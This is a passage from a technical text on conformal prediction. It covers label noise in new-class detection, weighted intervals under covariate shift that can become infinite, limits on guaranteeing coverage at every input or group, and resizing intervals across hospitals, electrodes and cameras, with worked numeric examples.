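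Suppose the relevant half of the training data has 99 points from a class, and α = 0.05. The method drops the class if fewer than four of those points score at or below the test input. If the test input does belong to the class, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the method wrongly drops the class with probability 4%. In general, for a test input from any known class, the set contains the correct label with probability at least 1−α.

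This guarantee limits false alarms, but it doesn't ensure that the method detects new classes. If a new species looks like a known one, the method will usually return the known label. Guan and Tibshirani therefore propose a way to estimate the detection rate under further assumptions.

The guarantee requires the inputs of each known class to have the same distribution in training and test data. Classes may become more or less common, and new ones may appear. A new wildlife camera with different lighting could violate this condition by changing how foxes look in the photos, and the method might then return empty sets for known species.

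Wrong labels in the training data can also weaken detection. In *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, Barreto de Farias and de Castro (2025) replaced some training labels with random ones. They used two simulated data sets and a collection of handwritten digits, with 0 to 5 in the training data and 0 to 9 in the test data. With up to 10% noise, average coverage stayed close to or above the 95% target, but the share of new-class inputs with empty sets fell sharply in all three experiments.

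A probable reason is that mislabelled points have low scores for their assigned class. If 10% of labels are random and there are two classes, about 5% of the points with each label belong to the other class. These points make up the lowest 5% of the scores, so they lower the cutoff below which the method drops a class. Checking coverage alone would not reveal the problem, because a lower cutoff makes the sets larger, which cannot reduce coverage.

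### Intervals that become infinite

Methods that weight the training data by likelihood ratios can respond to an unusual input by returning an infinite interval. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced this weighting for split and full conformal prediction, and JAW later applied it to the jackknife+. If w is the ratio of the test density to the training density, the weight at infinity is

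w(x) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)).

If this weight exceeds α, the finite values have total weight below 1−α, so the quantile is infinite and the interval is the whole real line.

Suppose there are 99 training points whose ratios sum to 99, and α = 0.1. The interval is infinite when w(x) exceeds 11, meaning the input is more than 11 times as common in the test environment as in training. The interval widens before w(x) reaches 11. At w(x) = 5.5, the margin in split conformal prediction has to cover 95% of the weighted errors, compared with about 91% at w(x) = 1.

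If the test and training environments have the same distribution, every ratio is 1 and the interval stays finite even at the most extreme input, because the ratio does not measure how far an input is from the training data. The weighting therefore does not treat an input differently for being rare if it is equally rare in both environments. The weighting corrects average coverage in the test environment, and an input that rare hardly affects the average.

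Tibshirani and colleagues tested the correction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They sampled test points so that certain values of two inputs were more common than in the training data. At a 90% target, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted test points on average, and the version weighted by the true ratios covered 90.8%.

The point where the interval becomes infinite can also guide the collection of new data. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2023) studies how to search for the input with the best outcome, such as the most effective drug candidate. A model chooses each new experiment, often at inputs far from the existing data, where its predictions are least reliable. In an example with eight data points, the usual rule picks a distant input. The paper's version directs the search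 towards inputs whose own weight is below α, where the prediction sets can still exclude some outcomes. The standard coverage guarantee doesn't strictly apply because each experiment depends on the earlier results, but coverage improved in the paper's experiments.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage everywhere

When inputs vary continuously, no method can return a finite interval at every input and guarantee coverage at each one without further assumptions. The proof changes the data distribution in a region so rare that the training data almost certainly contain no point from it.

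Take 1,000 training points and a target of 90% at every input. Choose a region of inputs with probability 1 in 100,000. The argument then has four steps:

1. Change the distribution inside the region only, by spreading the response evenly between −κ and κ for some enormous number κ.
2. The probability that any of the 1,000 training points falls in the region is at most 1%. With probability at least 99%, the training data are therefore the same under both distributions, and so is the interval.
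3. Under the changed distribution, an interval of any fixed length almost never contains a response from the region if κ is large enough. But the guarantee covers this distribution too, so the interval can be that short with probability at most about 10%.
4. Under the original distribution, it can then be that short with probability at most about 11%. This holds for every fixed length, so the interval must be infinite with probability at least 89%, on average over the inputs in the region.

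Duchi and colleagues prove a general version that also covers discrete inputs, as long as each value is rare enough compared with 1/n, such as a code with 100,000 equally likely values and only 1,000 training points. Their formula is 1 − α − 2√ε, where ε is n times the probability of the region. For the numbers above, it gives 70% instead of 89% because it uses a looser bound on how much the training data can differ.

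The same argument gives the limit for environments mentioned earlier. Suppose we have ten training hospitals and want the intervals to cover at least 90% of patients with probability at least 90% at *every* hospital. Suppose also that one in 1,000 hospitals is of a certain kind. With probability at least 99%, the training data include no hospital of this kind, so they would be the same even if the responses there were different. If the interval has the same length for every patient at a hospital, it must therefore be infinite with probability at least 89% at an average hospital of this kind.

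Hore and colleagues point out that, without assumptions about how the test distribution relates to the training data, no useful prediction set can guarantee coverage under every test distribution, even with a single source. The guarantee would have to hold even for test distributions concentrated in a tiny region around one input.

### Coverage for every large group

One way to weaken the requirement is to ignore very small groups. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) ask for coverage in every group that makes up at least a given share of the population, for example 95% coverage in every group that contains at least 10% of patients.

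A simple way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. The intervals then miss 0.5% of all patients, so even if every miss is in the same tenth of the population, the miss rate there is only 5%. However, everyone gets a much wider interval. Provably, no method can do essentially better on average length if the guarantee must hold for all data distributions and all groups of that size.

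This is hard because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common. The intervals can be shorter if we restrict the groups to a simple family, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient. The more complex the family, the more data we need.

### Weighted coverage over environments

For environments, Duchi and colleagues similarly choose a limited family of weight functions in advance. They say that the intervals succeed in an environment if they cover more than a share 1−α of its observations. For every nonnegative weight function g in the family, the method guarantees that

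E[g(E) × 1{success in E}] ≥ (1−δ) E[g(E)],

where E is the new environment and 1{success in E} is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. If g is 1 for rural hospitals and 0 for all others, this means that the intervals succeed at rural hospitals with probability at least 1−δ. If g is the number of beds, the success rate is at least 1−δ when each hospital counts in proportion to its size.

The weighted method adapts the multi-environment split method, using an approach that Gibbs and colleagues developed for single observations. The split method finds the margin Sₑ needed for success in each calibration environment and takes one quantile of these margins. The weighted method instead uses quantile regression to estimate how the 1−δ quantile of Sₑ depends on recorded features of the environment. It includes the new environment in this regression with a trial value for its unknown S, and uses the largest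 trial value that is at or below the fitted quantile.

If the only feature is whether a hospital is rural, this amounts to running the split method separately for rural and other hospitals. With δ = 0.1, a finite interval at a rural hospital requires at least nine rural calibration hospitals. With more features, we can add a penalty to keep the regression stable, but this weakens the guarantee by an amount that depends on the penalty.

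This method can also return an infinite interval when an environment is too unusual. Suppose 100 calibration hospitals have sizes spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 beds, the number of beds is the only feature, and δ = 0.1. Without a penalty, the interval is infinite for a hospital with more than about 5,100 beds, because the regression line can tilt to reach any trial value that far out, however large. At 3,000 beds the interval is still finite, but it relies on extending the line well beyond the data. The guarantee holds only for weight functions in the family, so it does not ensure coverage at hospitals of that size.

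### How one unusual environment widens all the intervals

If there are few environments or δ is small, one unusual training environment can set the margin for every new environment, as in the dopamine experiment.

Duchi and colleagues reduce this effect by *resizing*, which requires a few labelled observations from the new environment. They give the full algorithm for the split method and note that the jackknife-minmax and the hierarchical methods can use the same idea:

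1. In every calibration environment, choose L observations at random and compute the model's errors on them. Take a high quantile of these errors, such as the 95% quantile, as the environment's resizing factor.
2. Divide the errors on the environment's other observations by this factor, and let Sₑ be the ⌈(1−α)(r+1)⌉-th smallest of the r results.
3. Compute q from the values Sₑ as in the ordinary split method.
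4. Compute the resizing factor for the new environment from its L labelled observations, and multiply it by q to get the margin.

Suppose there are four calibration hospitals, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, so that q is the largest of four values:

| Hospital | Resizing factor | Sₑ without resizing | Sₑ with resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| C | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
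| D | 10.0 | 9.0 | 0.9 |

Without resizing, hospital D sets a margin of 9.0 days for every new hospital. With resizing, q is 1.0, so a new hospital with a factor of 2.2 has a margin of 2.2 days, and one as difficult as hospital D has a margin of about 10 days.

The guarantee is still (α, δ)-coverage, but it now applies to the observations in the new environment that we did not use for resizing. It requires two conditions:

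- The resizing factors of the calibration environments and the new one must be exchangeable.
- The factors must not depend on the data used to fit the model.

We should choose the same number of labelled observations in the same way in every environment, for example the first 30 patients at each hospital. If we took the first 30 at the new hospital but a random 30 at the others, the factors might not be comparable.

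### Resizing in the dopamine and wildlife experiments

Duchi and colleagues tested resizing on the dopamine and wildlife data, with the 95% quantile for the resizing factors. They used 30 labelled measurements from each electrode and 20 labelled photographs from each camera. In both experiments, the sets still succeeded in at least the target share of new environments, and their average size fell. For the electrodes, the reduction was clear at moderate values of 1−α but small when 1−α was close to 1.

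With so few labelled observations, the resizing factor is only a rough measure of difficulty. With the usual correction for sample size, the 95% quantile of 20 or 30 errors is the largest error, and with fewer than 19 errors it is infinite. A single unusual measurement can therefore make all the intervals for a new electrode too wide. If a calibration environment's factor is too small by chance, its Sₑ becomes too large, which can increase q and widen the intervals everywhere.

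An analyst without labelled data could instead estimate the factors from known features of the environments, such as the type of electrode, but this also helps only if these features predict how large the errors will be.

Resizing can help even when the new environment comes from a different population. If errors at a rural clinic are four times as large as at the city hospitals, the clinic's resizing factor will be about four times as large, and its intervals will widen accordingly. The guarantee no longer holds, but the width depends on errors observed at the clinic. The factor changes only the width, so if all predictions are five days too low, the intervals widen in both directions instead of moving up.

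Resizing also does not help with an unusual input if none of the labelled observations resemble it. In the example with five straight lines, the errors on 30 labelled observations near x = 1 would be small, and the interval at x = 100 would still miss a response that had levelled off at 10.
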